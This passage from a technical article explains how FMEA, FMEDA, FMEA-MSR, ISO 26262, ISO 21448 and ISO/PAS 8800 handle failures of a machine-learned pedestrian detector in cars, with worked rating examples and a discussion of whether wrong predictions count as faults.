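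Function analysis seems to be the hardest of these to learn. VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), a set of slides on a non-binding draft of the handbook, reports that only 4 of 29 respondents from trial courses on the AIAG side found this step clear, compared with 15 of 22 on the VDA side. The function of a pedestrian detector is harder to state than that of a plug because the detector lacks a complete specification.

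To help teams find failure modes, the handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) examined how well this list suits AI components, whose outputs are often categories such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". They consider "degraded" and "excessive" irrelevant for such outputs and treat a wrong value as a partial function. They also follow the handbook's rule that a wrong input is a failure of the preceding function. A blank image therefore belongs in the camera's row, and a pedestrian missed in a good image belongs in the detector's row.

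### What the three ratings measure

The ends of the three scales in VDA QMC's draft for design FMEA are roughly these:

| Rating | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | No discernible effect | Affects the safe operation of a vehicle or people's health |
| Occurrence | Prevention and a history of failure-free production virtually rule the failure out | Extremely high, or impossible to determine |
| Detection | Engineers have already validated the detection of the causes | No test can find the failure before the design goes into production |

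A higher detection rating means poorer detection. If the vibration test is a proven procedure and the new car will be used in the same way as the last one, the plug is rated 3. Deleting the timer that detects missing images would not change this rating, but without a test for weak catches it would be 10, even with the timer in place.

In a process FMEA, which analyses manufacturing, the detection rating reflects how likely the factory is to find a bad part before shipping it. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies process FMEA to the steps developers follow to train a neural network.

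The same distinction applies to the pedestrian detector. A thorough test campaign might find thousands of images in which the network misses someone, which would justify a good detection rating. The developers might then remove most of those misses by retraining the network, but the released car still cannot detect when it has missed a pedestrian.

### Risk priority numbers and action priority

For decades, teams multiplied the three ratings into a risk priority number (RPN):

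RPN = S · O · D

The formula gives a number between 1 and 1,000, and teams dealt with the highest numbers first. It is also used outside the car industry, for instance in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022).

The ratings are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. The product also treats the three ratings as interchangeable. A rare but potentially fatal failure (10 · 2 · 5) and a very common, slightly annoying noise (2 · 10 · 5) both score 100.

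There is no natural cut-off either. According to a rating guide from the consultancy Quality-One, no RPN makes action mandatory. A team that acted only on RPNs above 100 would ignore a dangerous failure rated 10 · 3 · 3 = 90 and work on a cosmetic one rated 3 · 6 · 6 = 108.

The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with an action priority of high, medium or low, which teams look up in a table of rating combinations. In the draft version, a failure with severity 9 or 10 and occurrence 6 or more has high priority whatever its detection rating. A failure rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 1 for detection therefore has high priority with an RPN of 60, while one rated 4, 5 and 6 has medium priority with an RPN of 120.

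For high priority, the team must improve its controls or document why the current ones are adequate. It should do so for medium priority and could do so for low priority. VDA QMC stresses in its slides that these levels rank the need for action, which is not quite the same as the size of the risk.

This is a better way to set priorities, but it doesn't change what the detection rating measures. To find out whether the car will detect a fault, engineers need one of two variants of FMEA.

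### FMEDA: adding failure rates and diagnostics

Failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) gives each failure mode its own failure rate and diagnostic coverage, so it accounts for the car's safety mechanisms. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on building safety arguments, explains that engineers use FMEDA to compute hardware metrics such as the single-point fault metric.

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a camera has a failure rate of 200 FIT, and each of its failure modes could keep the car from braking for a pedestrian.

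| Failure mode | Failure rate (FIT) | Safety mechanism | Coverage | Residual (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No images | 120 | Timer | 99% | 1.2 |
| Same image repeated | 50 | None | 0% | 50 |
| Corrupted image data | 30 | Checksum on each image | 90% | 3 |
| Total | 200 | | | 54.2 |

The timer works very well when images stop arriving, but it cannot detect a camera that keeps sending the same image on time. The single-point fault metric is 1 − 54.2/200, or 72.9%, which is too low even for ASIL B. If the camera numbered its images and the computer checked that the numbers kept rising, the check might cover 99% of the repeated images. That would reduce the residual rate to 4.7 FIT and raise the metric to 97.7%. Working through the failure modes one at a time reveals such gaps, which a single coverage figure for the whole camera would hide.

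The coverage figures are hard to obtain. According to *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), fault injection can measure them precisely but takes a lot of computing power. Injecting only a statistical sample of the faults takes less computing power but gives less confidence in the result.

*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* describes FMEDA as still largely manual, expensive and based on spreadsheets. It proposes that language models write first drafts, but says their tendency to invent facts is unacceptable in certification unless the models draw on a structured database that links each requirement to its evidence.

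FMEDA comes much closer than design FMEA to addressing whether the car detects a fault. But it starts from hardware failure rates, and there is no such rate for a network missing a pedestrian when the hardware is working correctly.

### FMEA-MSR: monitoring in the customer's hands

The second variant is the handbook's supplement for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR). AIAG and VDA (2019) describe it as an addition to design FMEA that links it to ISO 26262. SAE International (2021) has since added a similar supplement to its own FMEA standard.

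FMEA-MSR uses the severity scale of design FMEA and replaces the other two ratings. Frequency (F) rates how often the cause will occur in relevant driving situations over the life of the car. Monitoring (M) rates how reliably the car or its driver detects the problem and responds while the customer is using the car.

The monitoring scale runs from M = 1 (best) to M = 10 (worst). M = 1 means that the car always detects the fault automatically and responds in time, in any operating condition. M = 2 is almost as good, but covers only the relevant operating conditions. The ratings between M = 2 and M = 10 also count detection by the driver. M = 10 means that the car has no monitoring or detects the fault too late.

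"In time" means within the fault tolerant time interval. The Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020), a list of corrections, fixes two errors about this in the handbook's first edition. The original text required monitoring and response within the "fault handling time interval", which in ISO 26262 is the time that detection and reaction take. Read literally, any mechanism would have met this requirement, however slow. The original also defined the interval as the maximum time before a hazardous event, which the correction changes to the minimum. If a fault can cause a crash after anything from 0.4 to 3 seconds, the mechanism has to respond within 0.4 seconds.

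A successful response replaces the original effect with a milder one. Balboena Bregalda (2023), in *FMEA application to ensure cybersecurity*, explains that a detected error triggers an event with a less severe impact than the original fault. According to the documentation from Ansys, which sells FMEA software, the team sets the action priority using the severity of the mitigated effect when M = 1. At any other rating, the team must use the severity of the original effect.

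According to Balboena Bregalda, faults in the monitoring belong in the design FMEA, if the team thinks they need analysis. A team that used only FMEA-MSR could therefore miss a latent fault such as the welded cut-off switch.

### Two rows: a disconnected camera and a missed pedestrian

The table below shows how a team might rate the two cases for a car with a driver.

| | Disconnected camera | Missed pedestrian, healthy camera |
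|---|---|---|
| Cause | The plug works loose | The network does not recognise the person |
| Effect without monitoring | The car does not brake for a pedestrian | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Monitoring | A timer notices that images have stopped | None |
| System response | Emergency braking switches off and a lamp lights up | None |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
| Frequency | 3, from tests and repair records | 10, because it is unknown |
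| Monitoring rating | 2 | 10 |
| High priority in the draft? | No | Yes |

The team can copy much of the camera row from documents it already has. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) explains that car makers keep diagnostic specifications, which list each monitor with its trigger conditions, its reset conditions and the system's reaction. For the camera, the trigger might be five missing images in a row, and the reaction would include a yellow lamp, which usually indicates a severe fault that doesn't require the driver to stop immediately.

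A careful team would choose M = 2 or even 3, although it could argue for M = 1 because the timer works in any weather and on any road. If the plug slips out just as a pedestrian steps into the road, the lamp comes on half a second later and the driver has no time to react.

This small difference in M has a large effect on the severity. At M = 1, the team would rate a loss of emergency braking that comes with a warning. The draft scale has no obvious place for this, because emergency braking is neither essential for normal driving nor just a convenience, but a team might settle on 6. At M = 2, the severity goes back to 10. Even then, VDA QMC's extract does not include severity 10 with a frequency of 3 and a monitoring rating of 2 or 3 among its high-priority combinations. Without the timer, M would be 10 and the row would be high priority.

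The missed pedestrian is easy to enter on the form as a failure mode but hard to rate. The paper on medical machine learning lists a similar failure mode, in which the system overlooks a tumour and no specialist reviews the images before treatment.

M is 10 on this scale because nothing in the car monitors whether the detector has missed someone. The driver's ability to see the pedestrian and brake does not justify a better rating, because the driver would be reacting to the pedestrian without knowing that the detector had failed.

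The frequency is harder to estimate. SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians applies to individual images and depends on which images the testers chose, so it can't be used as a frequency on the road. The team would have to know how often the car encounters the scenes that cause misses.

Suppose tests on a closed track show that the network overlooks half of all pedestrians who are hidden behind an open umbrella. Suppose also that the car comes close to hitting a pedestrian once every ten hours, or 950 times in a life of 9,500 hours. If 1% of those people are behind umbrellas, the car will miss about five of them in its life:

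950 · 0.01 · 0.5 = 4.75

If it's one person in 100,000, only about one car in 200 will ever miss one. On the draft's scale, the first result would probably be a 9 ("likely to occur") and the second might be a 3 ("isolated cases"). The track tests supply the 0.5, but they don't measure how common umbrellas are, which will differ between a rainy city and a desert. Until someone measures this, any number below 10 is a guess, so the draft scale seems right to assign 10 to an unknown frequency.

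Umbrellas are also a cause the team has thought of. The worksheet has no row to rate for scenes that nobody has identified as a problem.

### What a row leaves out

FMEA considers one cause at a time. Low sun might lower a pedestrian's confidence score from 0.9 to 0.7, and a dirty windscreen might do the same. With a threshold of 0.5, each cause is harmless in its own row of the FMEA table, but together they could make the system miss the pedestrian. For this reason, engineers often add a fault tree analysis, which starts from the hazard and works back through combinations of causes. However, it can only combine causes that the engineers have listed.

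The rows also describe short chains of cause and effect. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025), a paper on finding the causes of factory breakdowns, describes this as a shortcoming of diagnosis based on FMEA alone. In the car, a box drawn slightly too high can lead, through the tracker, to late braking. The detector, tracker and brakes may come from three suppliers with separate FMEAs, and each supplier might rate its own part of this chain as minor.

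Timing now gets somewhat more attention. "Delayed function" is a recent addition to the list of failure modes, and FMEA-MSR takes the fault tolerant time interval into account. But Campean and colleagues point out that a correct but late value could count as an intermittent function or as no function at all, depending on how late it is. They also propose adding "early function", so that different teams classify the same event the same way. A row still has no place for a sequence of events, such as a pedestrian who appears in one image, vanishes in the next two and then reappears.

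The effect column is also harder to fill in for cars without a driver. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* notes that a design FMEA does not cover effects on the vehicle's surroundings, and that a complete or even representative set of scenes for studying a failure's effects is hard to find. For a missed pedestrian, the team would need such a set both to judge the effect and to estimate the frequency.

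## Whether a wrong prediction counts as a fault

In the FMEA worksheet, the cause of the missed pedestrian was "the network does not recognise the person", which only restates the failure mode. A proper cause would be something wrong with the car, but researchers disagree about whether a car can miss a pedestrian with nothing wrong with it. If a fault caused the miss, engineers have to prevent, find or control that fault under ISO 26262. If not, they have to show under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 that the remaining risk is acceptable.

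The disagreement is partly about definitions. ISO 26262 requires a fault to be an abnormal condition. Delseny and colleagues use a broader definition by the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, in which a fault is whatever people judge to have caused an error, including a mistake in the specification. Under Laprie's definition, a training set with too few pedestrians at night is a fault. Every training set has too few examples of something, however, and ISO 26262 would count this shortage as a fault only if it were abnormal.

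### Special faults, ordinary failures

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked whether machine learning has faults and failure modes that ordinary software lacks. They found that some faults only appear to be unique to machine learning. For example, a random change to a network connection while the car is driving is a conventional fault in the software that runs the network. Other faults, such as those in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set, exist only in machine learning.

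They found no special failure modes. They argue that a fault can only increase the finished component's error rate, which means more wrong outputs. Most failures of ordinary software are also wrong outputs for some input, so failure analysis doesn't need to change, and the recommendations in ISO 26262 apply as they stand. The only change they propose here is to require fault-finding tools designed for machine learning, for instance to trace misclassifications back to bad training data.

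The case for counting a wrong prediction as a fault is convincing for everything that happens after the detector. If the braking logic wrongly receives an empty list of pedestrians, the car behaves the same way whether a programming mistake or sparse training data caused the error.

The argument is less convincing for the causes. If faults can only increase the error rate, some errors must occur without them. Salay and colleagues accept this, and write that engineers must assume a learned component will sometimes fail. Suppose a network trained on perfect labels would miss 5% of pedestrians, and labelling mistakes raise this to 7%. Under this argument, a fault explains the additional two percentage points but not the original five. Nobody can tell from a single missed pedestrian whether the labelling mistakes caused the error.

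### The missing specification

Salay and colleagues credit the opposing argument to Spanfelner and colleagues, who assessed ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems. The standard assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely and then verify each stage of development against the specification. In machine learning, the specification is replaced by a training set, which is necessarily incomplete. Training also doesn't verify the network, because it only fits the network to the examples in that set.

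More data would not fully solve this problem, because it may be impossible to specify what counts as a pedestrian. People use the category without a definition, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only partly and examples have to supply the rest. A person on a kick scooter, a child in a pram and a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van are all borderline cases. If two careful people would label the same image differently, there may be no correct label for the network's output to deviate from, and therefore no error.

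The argument works well for borderline cases, but most pedestrians aren't borderline. An adult crossing the road on foot is clearly a pedestrian, even without a definition, and a detector that misses her is wrong. Engineers could not verify beforehand that the network would detect her because the specification was missing, but the miss is still an error.

One remedy is a partial specification. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. The software can use this rule to discard false detections but not to identify pedestrians it has missed, because being under nine feet tall is necessary for being a pedestrian but not sufficient.

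Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, replaces the complete specification with a contract that has two parts. The assumptions A describe the inputs for which the contract holds, and the guarantees G describe what the output must then satisfy. For a model M, the contract is

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For the pedestrian detector, the assumptions might be daylight, a clean lens and a person within 80 metres who is at least half visible. The guarantee might be that the detector places a box marked "pedestrian" within 50 centimetres of the person's true position. According to Burton, a requirement like "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too superficial until it specifies which characteristics define a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be when the system must still detect them, and how many misclassifications in a row are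 tolerable.

With a contract, developers can call an output wrong without defining every pedestrian. But if the team forgets people in wheelchairs when writing the guarantee, the network can miss all of them and still fulfil the contract. In Burton's approach, developers must separately argue that the requirements are complete.

Nobody can prove the contract for every possible image, so Burton replaces it with a probability. The share of inputs that satisfy the guarantee, out of those that satisfy the assumptions, must reach an acceptance criterion AC:

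P(G | A) ≥ AC

A single wrong prediction doesn't violate a requirement that allows some errors. SMIRK's requirements, for instance, allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians in individual images. One missed pedestrian is still an error, but whether the network meets this requirement depends on its miss rate over a large number of images.

### ISO 21448: functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

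ISO 21448 avoids the dispute by not requiring a fault. It attributes the hazardous behaviour to a functional insufficiency together with a triggering condition.

A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance, and in both cases the car does what its developers built it to do. If the requirements for the pedestrian detector mention only people who are standing or walking, nobody may notice that it cannot detect someone lying on the road. This is an insufficiency of specification. It is an insufficiency of performance if the requirements include people in dark clothing at night but the camera delivers too little contrast to find them.

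The triggering condition is the circumstance that makes the insufficiency cause hazardous behaviour, such as a person in a black coat on an unlit road. The insufficiency is present on every drive, but it has no effect until the car meets such a person. In this respect it closely resembles a systematic fault, such as the wrong camera height in the saloon, which does no harm until a pedestrian is in the way. Unlike the insufficiency, the wrong camera height deviates from what the developers intended.

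The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the network detects her | A man carries a canoe across the road, and the network would detect him, but nobody has tried |
| Unsafe | A person stands behind an open umbrella, and tests show that the network often misses her | A person wears a coat with a pattern that the network would miss, and nobody has noticed |

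Developers try to shrink both unsafe groups. They can make the known unsafe scenario safe by retraining the network on umbrellas or by restricting the function so that it doesn't have to deal with them. They first have to find unknown unsafe scenarios through testing, analysis or experience on the road. Unlike the FMEA worksheet, ISO 21448 explicitly makes these scenarios part of the work, although it can't list them either.

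Since some unknown scenarios will always remain, developers also need a limit on the risk. According to Burton, the standard requires quantitative acceptance criteria and validation targets, which are measurable values that developers use to argue that they have met the criteria. An acceptance criterion can be based on the principle, for example, that the new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces, or that its benefits must outweigh any new risks.

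ISO 21448 also deals with machine learning directly. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), a set of slides on the relevant standards, lists an annex called "Implications for Machine Learning".

### Burton's causal chain

Burton extends this idea into the development process. He starts from the usual chain of fault, error and failure and applies it to a trained model:

1. The training data or the model's architecture has limitations, for instance very few images of people holding umbrellas.
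2. The trained model therefore has an insufficiency, and tends to miss people whose heads and shoulders are hidden.
3. A triggering condition occurs when someone with an open umbrella steps into the road.
4. The model gives an erroneous output, a list without that person.
5. Later processing fails to compensate for the error, and the system takes an unsafe action.

The fifth step separates an error from a failure. If the model stops detecting a person who was on the road a moment ago, a plausibility check might flag the missing detection and keep the person's track active. The model has then made an error, but the system has not failed.

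Burton describes a parallel chain for errors caused by hardware or software faults in the computer that runs the model, and leaves that chain to existing functional safety standards. Both chains lead to the erroneous output, and this is fairly consistent with the argument that learned components have no special failure modes.

He also suggests an analysis similar to FMEA, with insufficiencies as the failure modes. The team would list each insufficiency with its causes, then evaluate the measures against it during design and operation. This would improve the worksheet entry for the missed pedestrian, because "too few umbrellas in the training data" is a cause someone can act on.

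### ISO/PAS 8800: AI errors and their causes

ISO/PAS 8800 combines the two older approaches for AI systems. According to its introduction, it addresses malfunctions by tailoring or extending clauses of ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies by extending the concepts of ISO 21448. It also provides a model of what causes functional insufficiencies. Its section on errors contains a causal chain, root cause classes and a classification of errors by their impact on safety.

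*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a network that detects road signs. Hawkins distinguishes AI errors caused by functional insufficiencies from those caused by random hardware failures or by systematic faults in the computer that runs the network. "AI error" therefore means a wrong output regardless of cause, and the cause determines how engineers deal with it. They must still meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and what Hawkins calls "classic systematic faults".

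This settles much of the dispute in practice, because a team can record a missed pedestrian as an AI error without first deciding whether anything was broken. The team still has to find the cause eventually, and it may never do so unless the car recorded the image. Engineers can run a recorded image through an undamaged copy of the network. If the copy also misses the pedestrian, the cause lies in the network's design or training. If the copy detects her, they should suspect the hardware or the software around the network.

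The specification adapts only some parts of ISO 26262. ISO's August 2024 draft lists Part 4 on system development, Part 6 on software and Part 8 on supporting processes. The published introduction refers only to the series as a whole, but the testing company UL Solutions still listed the same three parts in a February 2025 blog post. Part 5, which contains the hardware metrics, isn't among them. This suggests that the metrics are calculated the same way for a neural-network accelerator as for any other chip.

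UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gives an example of the causal model. The specification of the training data leaves out a kind of animal, so the data contain no images of it. An animal of that kind on the road is the triggering condition that reveals the gap, and the car may hit it.

Which documents apply also depends on the sensors. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings, so it doesn't cover an engine control unit that uses AI to improve the engine's performance, but ISO/PAS 8800 does. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 for a network that estimates a battery's remaining charge, because the system has no complex sensors. The pedestrian detector needs all three documents.

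ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. It assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this hasn't been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. A team can therefore follow the specification and still be unable to justify a limit on how many pedestrians the component may miss.

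ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a general report on AI in safety functions for all industries. It groups AI technologies by how well existing safety standards transfer to them, and ISO equates the report's Class I with AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have also been working on a technical specification on the subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft in December 2024, but the engineering company LHP refers to a 2025 edition, so ISO has probably published it.

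### Random or systematic?

People who agree to call a missed pedestrian an AI error may still disagree about whether the error is random or systematic. ISO 26262 addresses both kinds of failure in hardware, but only systematic failures in software.

A trained network in a car is normally fixed, so it makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same image. In that respect its mistakes look systematic. On the road, the light, pedestrians' clothing and the background keep changing, so the network almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Its missed detections therefore come at irregular intervals, and engineers can count them per hour as they count hardware failures.

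Delseny and colleagues argue that learned models are stochastic by nature and have both systematic and random errors. They conclude that current software standards don't apply to such models. If the standards took random errors into account, the acceptable error rate would belong in the specification, as it does for hardware.

The argument relies partly on variance, which in machine learning means error from a model's sensitivity to small changes in the training data. This randomness affects which network the developers get, but it ends with training, and every car then carries the same network. On the road, the randomness comes from the scenes the cars encounter.

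A wrong prediction can be described as systematic, because the insufficiency that causes it is built into the network, or as random, because the conditions that trigger it arrive more or less at random. The two descriptions are compatible, but they lead to different claims.

### What each reading lets an engineer claim

Engineers who treat wrong predictions as systematic errors can claim that they followed a suitable process and removed every cause they found. They can replay a recording in which the network missed a pedestrian and check that the retrained network detects the pedestrian. They can't derive an error rate from this evidence.

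The claim is also weaker for a network than for ordinary code. A developer who corrects the camera height in the saloon changes only one number, whereas retraining changes the whole network. Salay and colleagues point out that even a slightly different training set can produce a network with a very different structure, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments. The new network may detect the person behind the umbrella but miss someone the old one detected.

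Engineers who treat the errors as random can claim an error rate, compare it with a target and combine it with hardware failure rates. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) takes this approach and breaks down system-wide safety targets into quantitative requirements for components. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and combines it with the number of signs the car will encounter. If the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car passed 50 signs in that distance, it could miss at most 2% of them.

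Burton then converts this limit into a requirement for single images, using assumptions about the camera and the braking distance. The network must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the images in which one is within 80 metres. A network can reach this average by missing one image in 20 at every sign, but also by missing every twentieth sign completely, which is well over the original limit of 2%. He therefore suggests that a guarantee can also limit how errors are distributed, for instance by setting a maximum number of consecutive errors.

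A failure rate also depends on where people drive. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000. It would miss 0.06 obstacles per hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 per hour in the countryside with one obstacle an hour. The two rates differ by a factor of 60 for the same network. Both are far above the 10⁻⁸ per hour that ISO 26262 sets for random hardware failures at ASIL D, though most missed obstacles don't lead to a collision.

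The mix of scenes in the test matters just as much. Burton defines the measured failure rate as the number of test inputs that violate the guarantee divided by the number that satisfy the assumptions. This gives every input the same weight. Suppose a team tests 9,000 pedestrians by day and 1,000 at night, and the network misses 9 by day and 20 at night. The measured rate is 29/10,000, or 0.29%. If 30% of real encounters happen at night, the rate on the road is

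0.7 · 0.1% + 0.3 · 2% = 0.67%

This is more than twice the measured value. The team could correct for the share of night driving, but not for every feature of a scene that affects the network. As Burton notes, nobody can perfectly describe the distribution of inputs in a domain as complex as automated driving, so any measured rate is an approximation.

Showing that an error rate is low also takes a very large test. To claim with 95% confidence that a network misses at most one pedestrian in a million, a team needs about three million independent encounters with no misses. Ten million images of the same thousand people would not be enough, because images of the same person are not independent.

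Mathematical guarantees don't help much so far. Delseny and colleagues discuss a theorem by Vapnik and Chervonenkis that limits how far the error rate in operation can exceed the rate on the training data. For a model of complexity VC trained on N examples, the gap is roughly proportional to

√(VC / N)

With a complexity of 100,000, their example from deep learning, a gap of 0.00001 would require about 10¹⁵ examples. A camera taking ten images a second would need more than three million years to record them. They mention tighter limits for some cases, but consider the link between errors on a dataset and errors in reality an open problem.

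Using hardware failure rates also means assuming that failures in different cars are independent, which is rarely true of networks. When a memory chip fails in one car, the chips in other cars usually keep working, but if a new advertisement at a junction makes a network overlook people standing in front of it, every car with that network has the same problem there. The average failure rate across the fleet may still look low, even though the risk at that junction is very high.

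Delseny and colleagues compare the model's error rate with the system's acceptable risk. If the error rate is far lower, ordinary engineering faults dominate and existing standards are sufficient. If the two are similar, developers have to control both those faults and the model's errors. If the error rate is far higher, following the standards more strictly does not help, and the system needs an independent way to filter out the model's errors. A detector that may miss 7% of pedestrians in single images needs such a filter.

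Treating a wrong prediction as a systematic fault is better for finding and fixing its cause, but engineers also need to treat wrong predictions as random to judge whether the resulting detector is good enough. A safety argument for the pedestrian detector therefore needs both approaches. The error rate depends on driving conditions, so engineers should state those conditions whenever they give a rate.

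### Six hard cases

The following table applies the categories to the pedestrian detector.

| Case | Most natural category | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The training set contains wrong labels | Systematic fault in development | The labelling instructions didn't cover the case, which makes it an insufficiency of specification |
| A bit flips in a stored weight | Random hardware fault | Nothing, although the fault may be a safe one |
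| A person rides a vehicle missing from the training data | Functional insufficiency, with the vehicle as the triggering condition | The data specification included the vehicle and someone forgot to collect images of it |
| Dirt covers part of the lens | Triggering condition for a functional insufficiency | The car has a check that should have rejected the image, and the check was broken |
| Fog lies outside the ODD | No violation by the detector | The car should have recognised the fog and switched the function off |
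| The detector misses a pedestrian inside the ODD | Functional insufficiency | The cause turns out to be a hardware or software fault |

The flipped bit is the only easy case to classify. For the wrong labels, the category depends on documents rather than on the network. Suppose the labellers left out everyone in a wheelchair. If their instructions told them to label wheelchair users, they made a mistake, and the result is a systematic fault. If the instructions didn't mention wheelchairs, the labellers followed them correctly, and the specification is incomplete. Both cases could produce the same training set and the same network, which would miss the same people.

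The unfamiliar vehicle raises a similar problem over time. A training set collected before electric unicycles existed could not include them, so their absence was not abnormal. As they become common, a developer who still has no images of them looks increasingly negligent. Burton lists this kind of change in the world, known as distributional shift, among the causes of insufficiencies.

Whether a wrong prediction caused by a dirty lens counts as a fault depends on the system design. In the BSI example, Hawkins describes a step before the network that may reject images for reasons such as low light, high noise or detectable camera damage. A rejection could then put the car into a safe state. If a similar step is supposed to reject dirty images and a programming mistake stops it from running, this is a systematic fault under ISO 26262. If the step runs as designed but doesn't recognise a thin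 film of dirt, it has a functional insufficiency, in addition to the detector's.

If fog is outside the ODD and the contract assumes clear weather, a detector that misses everyone in fog still fulfils the contract, because the contract requires nothing when its assumption is false. The danger is that the assumption may not hold, so developers need a separate argument that the car uses the function only when its assumptions hold and detects when they no longer do. If the car relies on the driver to switch the function off, developers also have to consider drivers who don't, because ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

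The pedestrian missed inside the ODD is the most important case and the one the categories fit least well. "Functional insufficiency" is the right label, but it explains little about this particular miss. The car can fail to detect a person even when the component meets every requirement: the network's error rate is within its limit, its training data meet their specification, and all the hardware works. If such misses happen more often than the acceptance criterion allows, the requirements were too weak; otherwise, they are part of the risk that the developers accepted.

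### A hazard in a QM-rated feature

The choice of category can also determine whether anyone analyses an error. ISO 26262 sets no safety requirements for a hazard rated QM. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and two colleagues, all at the chip maker Qualcomm, argue that a team would be wrong to conclude from this that the components behind such a hazard need no further safety work.

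One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the steering wheel on motorways while remaining responsible for the car. The perception software has to establish that the car is on a suitable road before it offers the feature. In the hazardous case, the car is on a similar road next to a motorway, and the software wrongly identifies that road as the motorway. The driver accepts the offer, and the car calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

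The team analysed unintended activation under ISO 26262 and rated it S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM. Under ISO 21448, the team again rated the hazard S2 and C2, but that analysis has no exposure class. It requires a closer assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability above zero, including this one.

The QM rating depends on the exposure class:

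| Exposure, with S2 and C2 | Rating |
|---|---|
| E1 (very low probability) | QM |
| E2 (low probability) | QM |
| E3 (medium probability) | ASIL A |
| E4 (high probability) | ASIL B |

The QM rating is therefore correct for E2, but would be wrong for E3. Abbaspour and colleagues correctly note that a hazard with severity and controllability both at 1 is QM at any exposure, but both are 2 in their example. They also justify the rating by saying that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. This reason is questionable because the controllability class already accounts for what the driver can do and, as they acknowledge, the driver may not know where the feature is allowed.

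It makes sense to treat exposure differently for random hardware faults and location errors. Suppose cars spend 1% of their driving time on roads next to motorways. A random hardware fault that activates the feature can occur anywhere, so there is a 1% chance that the car is on such a road at that moment, and the low exposure reduces the risk. But the location error happens because the car is on such a road. The driving situation is itself the triggering condition, so the error is most likely where it is dangerous. An exposure class that assumes the error and the driving situation coincide only by chance can make the risk look much smaller than it is.

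The case shows that a QM rating under ISO 26262 doesn't rule out a hazard under ISO 21448. It doesn't show that the feature is unacceptably dangerous, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. They don't report how often the software mistakes its location or how often drivers notice in time.

The requirements derived in the paper are also only examples. One allows a single false classification per ten hours of driving, and the paper mentions a possible risk target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, ten hours is 1,000 kilometres, so the car could make 1,000 false classifications in a million kilometres. To meet the target, at most one of them could lead to an undesired event, and the example doesn't show that this would be the case.

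Analysing a situation separately could also lower the pedestrian detector's rating. In a car with a driver, a missed pedestrian was rated S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. If a team analysed people lying on an unlit road separately and rated this situation E2, the result would be QM. Yet the network is most likely to miss people in the dark and in unusual postures.

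## Failure modes of a learned detector and of its training process

An FMEA worksheet for the pedestrian detector could list two kinds of problem as failure modes. Wrong outputs from the finished detector, such as a missed pedestrian, belong in a design FMEA, while mistakes in building it, such as labelling instructions that leave out people in wheelchairs, belong in a process FMEA. The labelling mistake can cause the missed pedestrian, so a thorough team needs both worksheets and a way to trace entries between them.

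### Guide words for wrong outputs

Engineers can list wrong outputs using guide words, which are short prompts such as "no", "more" or "late". They combine each word with each quantity in a system and work out what the combination would mean. For a pipe, "more" combined with "pressure" might suggest a burst. The technique comes from the chemical industry, where it is called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

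Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, adapted HAZOP to perception, mainly for cameras with learned image processing. Others had already applied HAZOP to cameras for computer vision, but Molloy and McDermid knew of no established method for a complete learned perception system. They applied HAZOP's guide words at the point where the perception software passes its model of the surroundings to the software that decides what the car does. The decision software has nothing else to check this model against, so it must treat it as correct.

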